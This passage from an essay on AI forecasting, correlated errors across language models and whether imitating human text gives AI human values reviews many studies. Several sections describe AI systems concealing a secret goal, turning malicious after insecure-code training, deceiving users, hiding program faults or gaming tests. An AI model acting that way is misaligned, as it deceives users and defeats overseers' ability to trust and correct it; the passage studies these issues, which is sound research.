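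Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
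| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both test scores than most forecasters. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

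The table overstates how often forecasters went wrong, because its rows are related. Someone who expected AI research to slow down would have guessed too low on all five, so the five errors are closer to one big mistake than to five separate ones.

Some forecasts have been more accurate, at least when they looked only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was too low by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and by 20 on the cybersecurity test Cybench.

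### Inherited or arrived at separately

AI forecasters could have inherited their doubts from people. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Wave 2* of LEAP, its expert panel. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. Sceptics on the panel wrote that such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about them. A model that had learned to write like an expert would have learned to express the same doubts.

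But people and AI systems may also have arrived at 5% by using the same method. Good forecasters start from how often similar events have happened, and one solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, close to their 5%. This method works well on most questions about elections and wars, because next year usually resembles earlier years, but it works badly for something changing as fast as AI. If AI forecasters learned the method from human forecasters, they learned the source of the error too, even if they never copied the 5% estimate.

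The prize's rules also lowered some forecasts, because the institute recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says this is largely why he gave only a 2% chance by 2027, but 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2026 proofs therefore cannot count before 2028, so a low forecast for 2027 may still turn out to be technically correct. The rule is less likely to explain the 5%, since anyone who applied it to 2026 should have given a forecast of practically zero.

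The panellists also had to decide whom to believe. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland gave this more weight than anything else, but had to judge whether it was a serious estimate or hype. Many of the less optimistic panellists ignored it or dismissed such statements from companies. It is usually sensible to ignore what a company says about its own products, but in this case a rival company announced a proof about 20 months later.

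Todd adds that progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one, which was reasonable but turned out badly. He also made an arithmetic mistake, in that he tended to think of a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as a rise of two points. When scores grow by a constant factor, that step is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

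Most of the text about AI that an AI forecaster learned from describes systems weaker than itself. A forecaster that relied on this text would underestimate current systems, even where the writers were accurate at the time.

One could separate some of these explanations by giving an AI forecaster the same rising curve twice, once labelled as AI's scores on a mathematics test and once unlabelled. If it predicted slower growth with the label, human opinions about AI would probably be lowering its forecast. If it predicted the same growth both times, the error would more likely come from how it extends trends.

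Human forecasters can change their minds when results come in. In 2025, de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. He dropped this objection once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. An AI system that searches the news can make the same correction, and later models will learn from text that describes the mistake.

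### Catching an error that the sources missed

The best reason to doubt that models will keep every consensus error is that human text contains much more than conclusions. It also includes measurements, objections from unconvinced colleagues, and manuals on finding flaws in studies. A model trained on all this could apply a statistician's criticism to a paper the statistician never saw, or detect that one field's data contradict another field's doctrine. The majority view would still be the most likely continuation of most texts, but a model that reasons before it answers could reach a different conclusion.

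Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They concluded that models can support systematic audits of research but cannot replace expert judgment. An audit like this can catch a wrong calculation or a result that depends on an odd choice of method, but not an error of selection. If a trial was published because of a lucky sample, analysing that sample again will give the same result.

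Convincing evidence would require a model to identify errors that its training text doesn't correct, without rejecting many sound beliefs. Suppose researchers collect 200 claims that nearly all experts accepted in 1950, of which 20 later proved false. They ask a capable model trained only on earlier text to pick the 30 most doubtful. The limit is necessary because a model could catch every error by doubting all 200. Picking at random would find three of the false claims on average, so finding 15 would be strong evidence that the model can recognize errors that its sources missed.

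A similar test could use recent papers that nobody has tried to replicate. The model would predict which ones would fail to replicate, and other researchers would then repeat the studies. This test works with the best current models, so it avoids the weakness of small vintage ones. To pass, a model's predictions should have to be more accurate than those of the formula based on p-values. The models in Thelwall's study would probably not pass, since their false alarms had nothing to do with mistakes in the articles.

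Both tests depend on a later result that settles who was right. If a model concluded from the archives that most diplomats are wrong about deterrence, such a result might never come. The main reason to take the conclusion seriously would then be the model's record of catching errors in medicine or physics, and diplomats could fairly reply that their field is different.

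## Whether agreement between models shows that they have found the truth

Suppose a minister asks three companies' AI models whether sanctions would make a neighbouring government back down, and all three answer no. The models may agree because the evidence favours that answer, which would be convergent competence, or because they learned the same opinion from the same books, in which case they would agree whether or not it was true. The minister may still find their answers as reassuring as agreement among three doctors.

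### What shared sources do to the evidence

Suppose that each model answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that the minister initially considers both answers equally likely. If the models err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). A unanimous answer is then right about 98% of the time (0.512 / 0.520). If the models always repeat the same source, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one model's answer.

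Now suppose that the models repeat a common source on half of the questions and err independently on the other half. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.520) ≈ 86%.

In this case, asking more models makes a unanimous answer less reliable. With ten models, the figure falls to 82%. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so a unanimous answer probably comes from the common source.

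Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. If two students both write that Lyon is the capital of France, a teacher has more reason to suspect a common source than if both write Paris, which they could have learned separately.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

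Models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. After allowing for the developer, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 14 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more alike.

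Models could share these mistakes without having learned them from the same texts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of those who err and the others 20% each, two independent test-takers who are both wrong will agree 44% of the time. Accurate models mostly miss the trickiest questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting. Some of their shared "mistakes" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that a panel of 32 models unanimously contradicted the human answer on 38 items in one test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. It cautions that differences in difficulty between items can also make errors cluster this way.

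Difficulty cannot easily explain why some pairs of equally capable models share more mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a cause in how models write. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how many patterns of wording each pair shared by measuring how much better the pair's responses compressed together than apart. Pairs with fewer shared patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Because some wrong options are easy to mistake for the right answer, Tieman and Markou used the other models' wrong answers to calculate how much agreement to expect. This adjustment also subtracts any mistake that all the models learned from the same texts, so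 their measure probably misses much of the effect of a common source.

Other tests have no tempting options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models estimated quantities, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. By the variance formula for averages, 30 estimates with that correlation are worth fewer than two independent ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 leading models from 21 providers. All of them were wrong on 5.2% of open-ended mathematics questions, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors. The models need not have given the same wrong answers, though, so some of those questions may have been too hard for all of them.

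### Whether a second company's model helps

People often use one model to check another, and choose a checker from a different developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much this can help. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

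p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families, both accept 9.8%. At 0.26, the average between families, both accept 8.2%. The study used classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. In the study's measurements, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

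They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the answers. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The minister could try this with opposite claims about sanctions. But the check would not expose a false doctrine that the models hold consistently, because they would accept it and reject its opposite.

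A model from another company is more useful in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. They never all agreed on a wrong answer to the 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and did so on only 0.4% of problems in the MATH-500 test set. Choosing the most common answer also worked better than having one model grade the candidate answers. Liu concludes that unanimity is trustworthy in mathematics and less so in science, but the four models were unanimously wrong slightly more often on another set of olympiad problems (4%) than on graduate-level science questions (3%).

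The figure was 14% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Liu attributes this to the test's ten-option format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. But wrong answers should coincide by chance more often on the science questions, which have only four options. A misconception shared by the models seems at least as likely an explanation.

Agreement can be even less reliable on subjects that few people write about. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

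The content of shared mistakes sometimes suggests where they came from. The four models in the study of American social norms made correlated errors, and all underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the cinema, perhaps because writers use "mumble" unflatteringly. The number of shared mistakes alone is less informative. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models made 172 unanimous mistakes about the features of 300 writing systems, but the questions were yes-or-no, so models that were all wrong had to give the same answer.

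### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument that models converge because they are modelling the same world concerns how they represent things internally. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph of an object and a sentence about it are both shadows, and a sufficiently good learner could work back to the object from either.

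Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's case for convergent competence, except that it concerns representations rather than skill.

To test the hypothesis, they compared vision models with language models on images from Wikipedia and their captions:

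1. Take an image and find the ten other images whose representations in the vision model are closest to it.
2. Take its caption and find the ten other captions whose representations in the language model are closest to it.
3. Count how many of the ten images belong to those ten captions. Two matches out of ten give a score of 0.2.
4. Average the scores over all 1,024 pairs.

Random representations would score about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, up to 0.16. Some of the vision models had learned only from images, so they could not have absorbed writers' opinions. The similarity is therefore harder to attribute to a common source than agreement between chatbots is, although people had chosen what to photograph. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 out of a possible 1 meant strong similarity with some noise or mostly dissimilarity.

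Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common, because their representations contain more numbers and they have more layers among which researchers can search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and counting only similarity beyond that of the shuffled pairs. The trend for more capable models to be more alike then weakened sharply on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by comparing each item's nearest neighbours.

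They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove similarity in the overall layout, so whether networks converge on that layout remains an open question.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours extends to fine detail. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well with each other at that size. The score stayed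 stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so vision and language models do agree on broad categories. But newer language models did not continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Two models can represent things in similar ways and still give false answers. A model trained on the medical journals of 1975 and one trained on today's would both represent ulcers as closely related to stomachs and acid, even though only the second would have learned that bacteria cause many ulcers. Similar representations show that models organize concepts in similar ways, which is some evidence of convergence, but they don't show that the models' answers are correct.

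### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train models on collections of text with different amounts of overlap and count the mistakes they share. If they shared fewer mistakes as the overlap shrank, the common texts would be responsible. Today's large models are unsuitable for this test. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls complete independence of their training data "unattainable", because most draw on the same web pages, books and encyclopedias. Researchers can keep the texts separate for small models, but separate texts may still repeat the same opinion, just as two historians who studied under the same professor can make the same mistake in different books.

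Models' training data is more separate when each model learns from a different language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned from a separate collection of text in one of nine languages. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of models averaged 0.78 on translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Similarity grew with the amount of training text, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but was lower for distant languages (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and 0.82 for English and German).

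Zhou and colleagues also transferred facts between models. They took the English model's internal activity for one country, rotated it to fit the German model and inserted it where the German model was processing another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital as the answer in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% when they inserted random activity. The models had evidently organised such facts in compatible ways without sharing any text.

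*Double Trouble* (2026) found a limit to this compatibility. Adding a second language in training changed where a model placed new English concepts by more than the ordinary variation between English-only runs. These language studies also measured representations rather than shared mistakes. Writers in every language correctly name the capital of France, so a better test would ask single-language models about disputed matters. Even then, the models' training texts might not be fully independent, because doctors and diplomats read each other in translation.

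Date-limited models could provide a similar comparison between periods. If one model were trained only on text from before 1914 and another only on text from after 1990, their agreement about alliances would not come from one generation's fashion. But the later writers had read the earlier ones and may have taken the view from them.

Forecasts can be checked against what later happens, so they can show whether models that agree are right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the models work like a single oracle with some noise. But on each question, the calculation subtracts the same outcome (1 or 0) from every model's forecast, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose that half of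 the events happen and that two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 is the variance of each forecaster's probabilities. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would avoid the problem.

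The most informative questions would be ones that nearly all experts got wrong in the same way, even though the evidence against them was already available. Models that had learned from a common source would mostly repeat the experts' mistake, whereas if models followed the evidence, the better ones would increasingly agree on the right answer. The forecasts of AI progress in mathematics are one such case, and the best AI forecasters were wrong along with the best human ones. But that was a single event, and people and AI systems may have made the same mistake because they used the same method.

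Such an outcome may never settle a question about deterrence, but the minister could still learn more from models whose sources were biased in opposite directions. Suppose one model was trained only on American accounts of the Cold War and another only on Soviet ones, and both gave the answer that a particular American threat had made the Soviet Union back down. Soviet writers had little reason to invent that claim, so the agreement would be stronger evidence than the same answer from a dozen models trained on the same American memoirs.

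## The argument that imitation gives an AI human values

Value anchoring means that an AI's aims stay near human ones because it learned its behaviour from human text. For example, a model learns from memoirs and dispatches what an ultimatum commits a government to. These texts also record what the senders of ultimatums wanted, sometimes peace and sometimes revenge. A model that learns from them to judge like a diplomat may also come to pursue what diplomats pursue.

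### Knowing, enacting and holding a value

An actor who plays a kind doctor in a long-running television series, improvising most of his lines, has to know what kindness requires, or he would get the part wrong. He also enacts kindness by treating every patient on set with patience and sympathy. It doesn't follow that he would give up an evening to drive a sick neighbour to hospital. Someone who values kindness usually would, because kindness motivates them even in situations no script covers, and even when doing something else would benefit them more.

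The example gets harder if the actor never drops the part, and for forty years drives neighbours to hospital even when nobody is watching. The neighbours then have little reason to care what he feels. For safety, one can therefore define holding a value by behaviour, as long as this includes behaviour in situations unlike any in training and in situations where the system could gain by acting otherwise. But people can least easily test these situations in advance. The pessimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue about AI by Zack Davis, points out that a con man may repay $5 in the hope of borrowing more.

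The argument for value anchoring gets from knowing to holding in four steps:

1. Human text is full of values, so a model that predicts it well has to know them.
2. A model that reproduces human behaviour also reproduces the aims behind it.
3. Those aims extend to new situations, as the model's concepts do.
4. Later training leaves the aims largely in place.

### Text teaches bad values as well as good ones

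Hardly anyone disputes that models learn what people value. Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that they do so with almost no extra effort, because people love to discuss their values and so provide plenty of data. He adds that language models can already distinguish ethical situations from unethical ones about as well as people do.

But the same text contains fraudsters' emails, torturers' memoirs and many fictional villains. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe an example from their work at Anthropic, in which they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning. Their opening said, in effect, that the model should not reveal its secret goal, and left the model to name that goal. It wrote "making paperclips", then gave the user a polite answer that didn't mention paperclips. Paperclips are the standard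 example in stories about an AI that takes over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from the stories.

Text may also make people look better than they are. In the climate study described earlier, belief and action went together much more closely in a model's simulated answers than among the real participants. This could be an advantage for value anchoring, since the values people profess are often better than their conduct.

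### How training selects a character

If text supplies every kind of value, a model's behaviour depends on which values training brings out. Marks and colleagues think training does this through personas, which are characters with their own manners and aims. In pretraining, a model learns from text to simulate a huge range of them, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then strengthens and refines one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They say the idea is not new, and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

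On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose that a model initially gives a 90% probability to the Assistant's being a careful programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Developers then train it on an answer that puts a security hole into a program for no apparent reason. A careful programmer would write that answer one time in 1,000, a careless one one time in 20, and a malicious one every other time. By Bayes' rule, the malicious character's probability rises from 1% to

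(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 48%,

and a second such answer raises it to about 92%. Real training is probably not this tidy, and Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to equate the two. But the account would explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why this mostly didn't happen when the user had asked for insecure code, because a helpful programmer would then have written it too.

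A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that its account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so the account would also have fitted a model that stayed friendly. In the example, if careless programmers were as likely as malicious ones to write the bad answer, they would still be nine times as probable as malicious ones. A co-author replied that the real training examples were too blatant to be ordinary carelessness. About a sixth of them used a command that lets every user of a computer change a file, though nobody had asked for it.

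The commenter conceded that for another result, the opposite outcome would have been harder to explain with the same account. A model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. This is better evidence for the account, though a correct prediction made before the experiment would be stronger.

### Whether a copy of the behaviour has the same aims

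Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless someone finds a way to prevent it, but he accepts part of the case for imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says that there are only two ways an AI can achieve impressive things in practice. It can search for actions that bring about a desired result, which makes it ruthless by default because nothing in the search rules out lying or stealing. Or it can do what a skilled person would do, in which case it is not ruthless by default because the people it imitates are not.

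*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a similar argument about the worst case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then let humanity go extinct. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and imitation training penalises bad imitations. The historical part is weaker than it looks, because no human has ever had the opportunity, and some would surely take it. The claim that few of them would let everyone die is more convincing.

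The best-known objection is that predicting people doesn't require being like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. Getting drunk herself would not help, because she might then mix up drunk Alice and drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would remove any tendency to get drunk.

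People often predict someone else's anger by letting themselves feel a little angry. But Yudkowsky and Soares say this works only because human brains are so alike, and a language model starts out with nothing like a human brain. They imagine a company training a model on only kind things people have written. They say the model might move them both to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

The optimist in Davis's dialogue replies with the example of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained to predict the answers to such sums learned to place the numbers around a circle and calculate with their positions. In this case, learning to predict the answers meant learning to do the arithmetic. The pessimist says that arithmetic is a special case because it consists only of knowledge, whereas being nice takes more than knowing what niceness is. The optimist asks why being nice would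 make nice behaviour harder to predict, the way being drunk makes it harder to predict drunks. She adds that as long as the actress stays in character, it doesn't matter whether she is really drunk.

I think the optimist is right about drunkenness, which impairs any kind of thinking, but this only removes one reason to expect a difference.

 It gives no positive reason to think that a model which predicts kindness is moved by it.

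The pessimist also argues that a model of a nice person need not control the AI, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't control your brain. The optimist answers that this assumes the AI already contains an agent with other aims, separate from its predictions. Alexander's comparison with the brain suggests that the training task can't settle whether an AI has aims of its own, because people also predict their next sensations and nobody concludes from this that they have no aims.

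Cohen and Hutter doubt that training would produce such a hidden agent. If part of a network had its own aims and behaved well only to survive training, it would have to keep passing on the predictions of another part that imitates people in order to score well. They argue that this job takes no intelligence, so training should put the agent's share of the network to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

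Marks and colleagues looked for signs that Claude has aims outside the character it plays, as an actress does offstage. When they left out the usual chat format and entered only a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a programming file and continued it. A base model might have done the same, and nothing in the output suggested hidden aims.

In another test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of answering it. The user was tossing a coin to choose between a probability problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails), and the text stopped just before the result. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had evidently spread to text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues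 don't think such observations settle whether the underlying model has aims of its own. If it does, its aims in this test resembled the Assistant's.

Even if every character a model plays has human aims, the system as a whole may not. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 only when asked about those Olympics. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users.

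### Whether the aims extend to new situations

Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Millidge expects the reverse, mainly because he thinks judging a result is much easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof, for example, is easier than finding one. Young children know when things are not going as they want long before they can do much about it. A system that is unsure whether something is good can cautiously assume that it is bad, but there is no such simple rule for acting well in an uncertain world.

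Millidge also points to the reward models used in RLHF, which are often a very small addition to a language model. In the simplest case, the language model turns an answer into a list of numbers h, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

If the list has 8,000 numbers, training has to find only 8,000 weights, while the language model itself has billions. Such a small addition is enough, which suggests that the language model had already learned most of what it takes to recognise an answer people like.

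These are good reasons to expect an AI to know what people value, even in unfamiliar situations, but much weaker reasons to expect it to act on that knowledge. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that partly acts on trained habits, and that a system which searches for high reward may find answers that the reward model rates too highly. Judging is also harder in domains with little feedback than his examples suggest. Most people can tell that a war is bad, but a government has to judge a policy before anyone knows whether it will lead to war.

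Two aims can also lead to the same behavior throughout training and to different behavior later. Davis's characters discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. The optimist notes that placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training games was enough to prevent this. The pessimist asks whether she could have predicted the mistake, since with a very powerful system there might be no chance to correct it afterwards.

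For a language model, the corresponding pair might be "do what is kind" and "do what people would call kind". A commenter on the dialogue recalls an example of Christiano's in which a system labels videos by predicting what label a person would give. If a video offered the person $100 to call it an apple, the system might label it an apple, whereas a system that had learned what apples look like would not.

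*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour that fits human values. On this view, an AI could fully understand what its developers wanted and still not aim at it.

### Whether later training leaves the aims in place

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse the characters a model already has, because this is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They compare it to evolution, which made wings and flippers out of the same forelimb bones. They are less sure this will hold in the future, because much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. However, they saw no sign of their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

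In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), Bostock accepts the persona account as roughly true but argues that it still fails for superintelligence. If a baby is crawling between a robot and the coffee machine, a friendly character will not kick the baby out of the way, and plenty of human text explains why. But no text shows how a kind superintelligence behaves, and such a system would have options that people have no concepts for. Bostock invents a name for one such option, "plorking humanity's greenge", and asks what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about it.

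People's values would also have to grow if people became far more intelligent, but Bostock thinks they would grow differently. Nobody would choose to mature by being rewarded and punished for their answers to endless programming problems. He therefore expects RLVR to turn a human-like character into something people would not, on reflection, want to become.

One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also lack an example of a kind superintelligence to copy, so the comparison depends on what method they would use. Another expected no sudden moment at which a model has to guess how a superintelligence behaves. This commenter thought that traits developers had strengthened all along would mostly persist, and that if a model's character turned bad once the model had power, that character had probably been superficial from the start. This seems plausible for gradual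 training, but it leaves open which traits become stronger when a model is trained on checkable tasks.

An AI could also keep the words for a value while their meaning changed. A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which training for long tasks gradually distorts an AI's honesty. The AI still considers itself honest, but no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. Developers commonly try to limit such changes by penalising a model for departing from its base model's predictions, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system.

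Byrnes has a more general reason for rejecting the idea that imitation will keep superintelligence safe. He thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually build systems that search for whatever works. In such a system, "it's bad to lie" easily becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". His concession about imitation therefore covers only systems whose abilities still come mainly from people.

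### What can correct a skill and what can correct a value

A failed result can expose a bad habit of calculation, as in the earlier example of the suspension bridge, but it cannot expose an unwanted aim. Suppose a model has learned from programmers' writing to hide known faults from customers. Hiding a fault doesn't make a program fail, so the model can keep doing it until a person notices and objects. If the tests reward programs that merely look finished, training may strengthen this tendency.

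Human judgment can be a useful check on values. Whether taking a phone call in church is rude depends largely on what people think, and their judgment may be the best available guide to whether hiding a fault is wrong. But raters see only what a model does in front of them, so their ratings are better evidence that it acts in line with a value than that it holds one.

Raters also make mistakes, and random mistakes are less of a problem than systematic ones. Davis's optimist points out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still the most common. A commenter replies with Yudkowsky's observation that human raters' errors are regular and predictable. A model that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn those errors too.

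In a low-feedback domain, however, skills are no easier to check than values. Suppose a model has learned from memoirs that firmness deters aggression, and that a government should keep its promises to a weak ally even at some sacrifice. No program can test either the theory of deterrence or the commitment to the ally. If later training leaves the theory unchanged because it can't be scored, the commitment may remain unchanged for the same reason. The gap Yudkowsky expects between an AI's abilities and its aims should then be narrower in diplomacy than in programming. In diplomacy, both the abilities and the aims would stay close to what diplomats wrote, including where the diplomats were wrong.

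The theory of deterrence and the commitment to weak allies may still not be equally secure. Training on mathematics could improve a model's reasoning enough for it to find a flaw in the theory, but better reasoning would correct the commitment only if the commitment rested on a factual mistake. The theory can also fail visibly, if an ally stands firm and the enemy invades anyway. An AI that abandoned weak allies whenever doing so benefited it might achieve its aim, and the result would give it no evidence against that aim.

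## How firmly values learned from text hold under further training

A model that has learned from memoirs to stand by weak allies could lose that commitment in later training. Researchers can test how well a value holds by measuring a model's behaviour before and after further training.

### A measure of firmness

The firmness of a disposition has two parts: how far it moves under a given amount of further training, and whether it returns afterwards. Suppose a model breaks its promises in a share r of test situations before the training and r′ after it. It could have got worse by at most 1 − r, so its shift as a fraction of the largest possible one is

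Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares models after harmful training using a formula in which a rise from 10% to 55% gives a shift of 0.5.

Suppose a model broke its promises in 45% of situations after pretraining and in 9% after post-training, and later chemistry training raises the figure to 18%. Its return is (18 − 9) / (45 − 9), which means it has gone a quarter of the way back to its rate after pretraining. The same calculations work for competence if the share of problems the model gets wrong replaces the share of situations in which it breaks its promises.

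A measure of how firmly values hold means little without a description of the further training. An official who spends a year on fisheries policy will probably stay as loyal to small allies as before, but a year under a minister who promotes people for breaking promises would test that loyalty much harder.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

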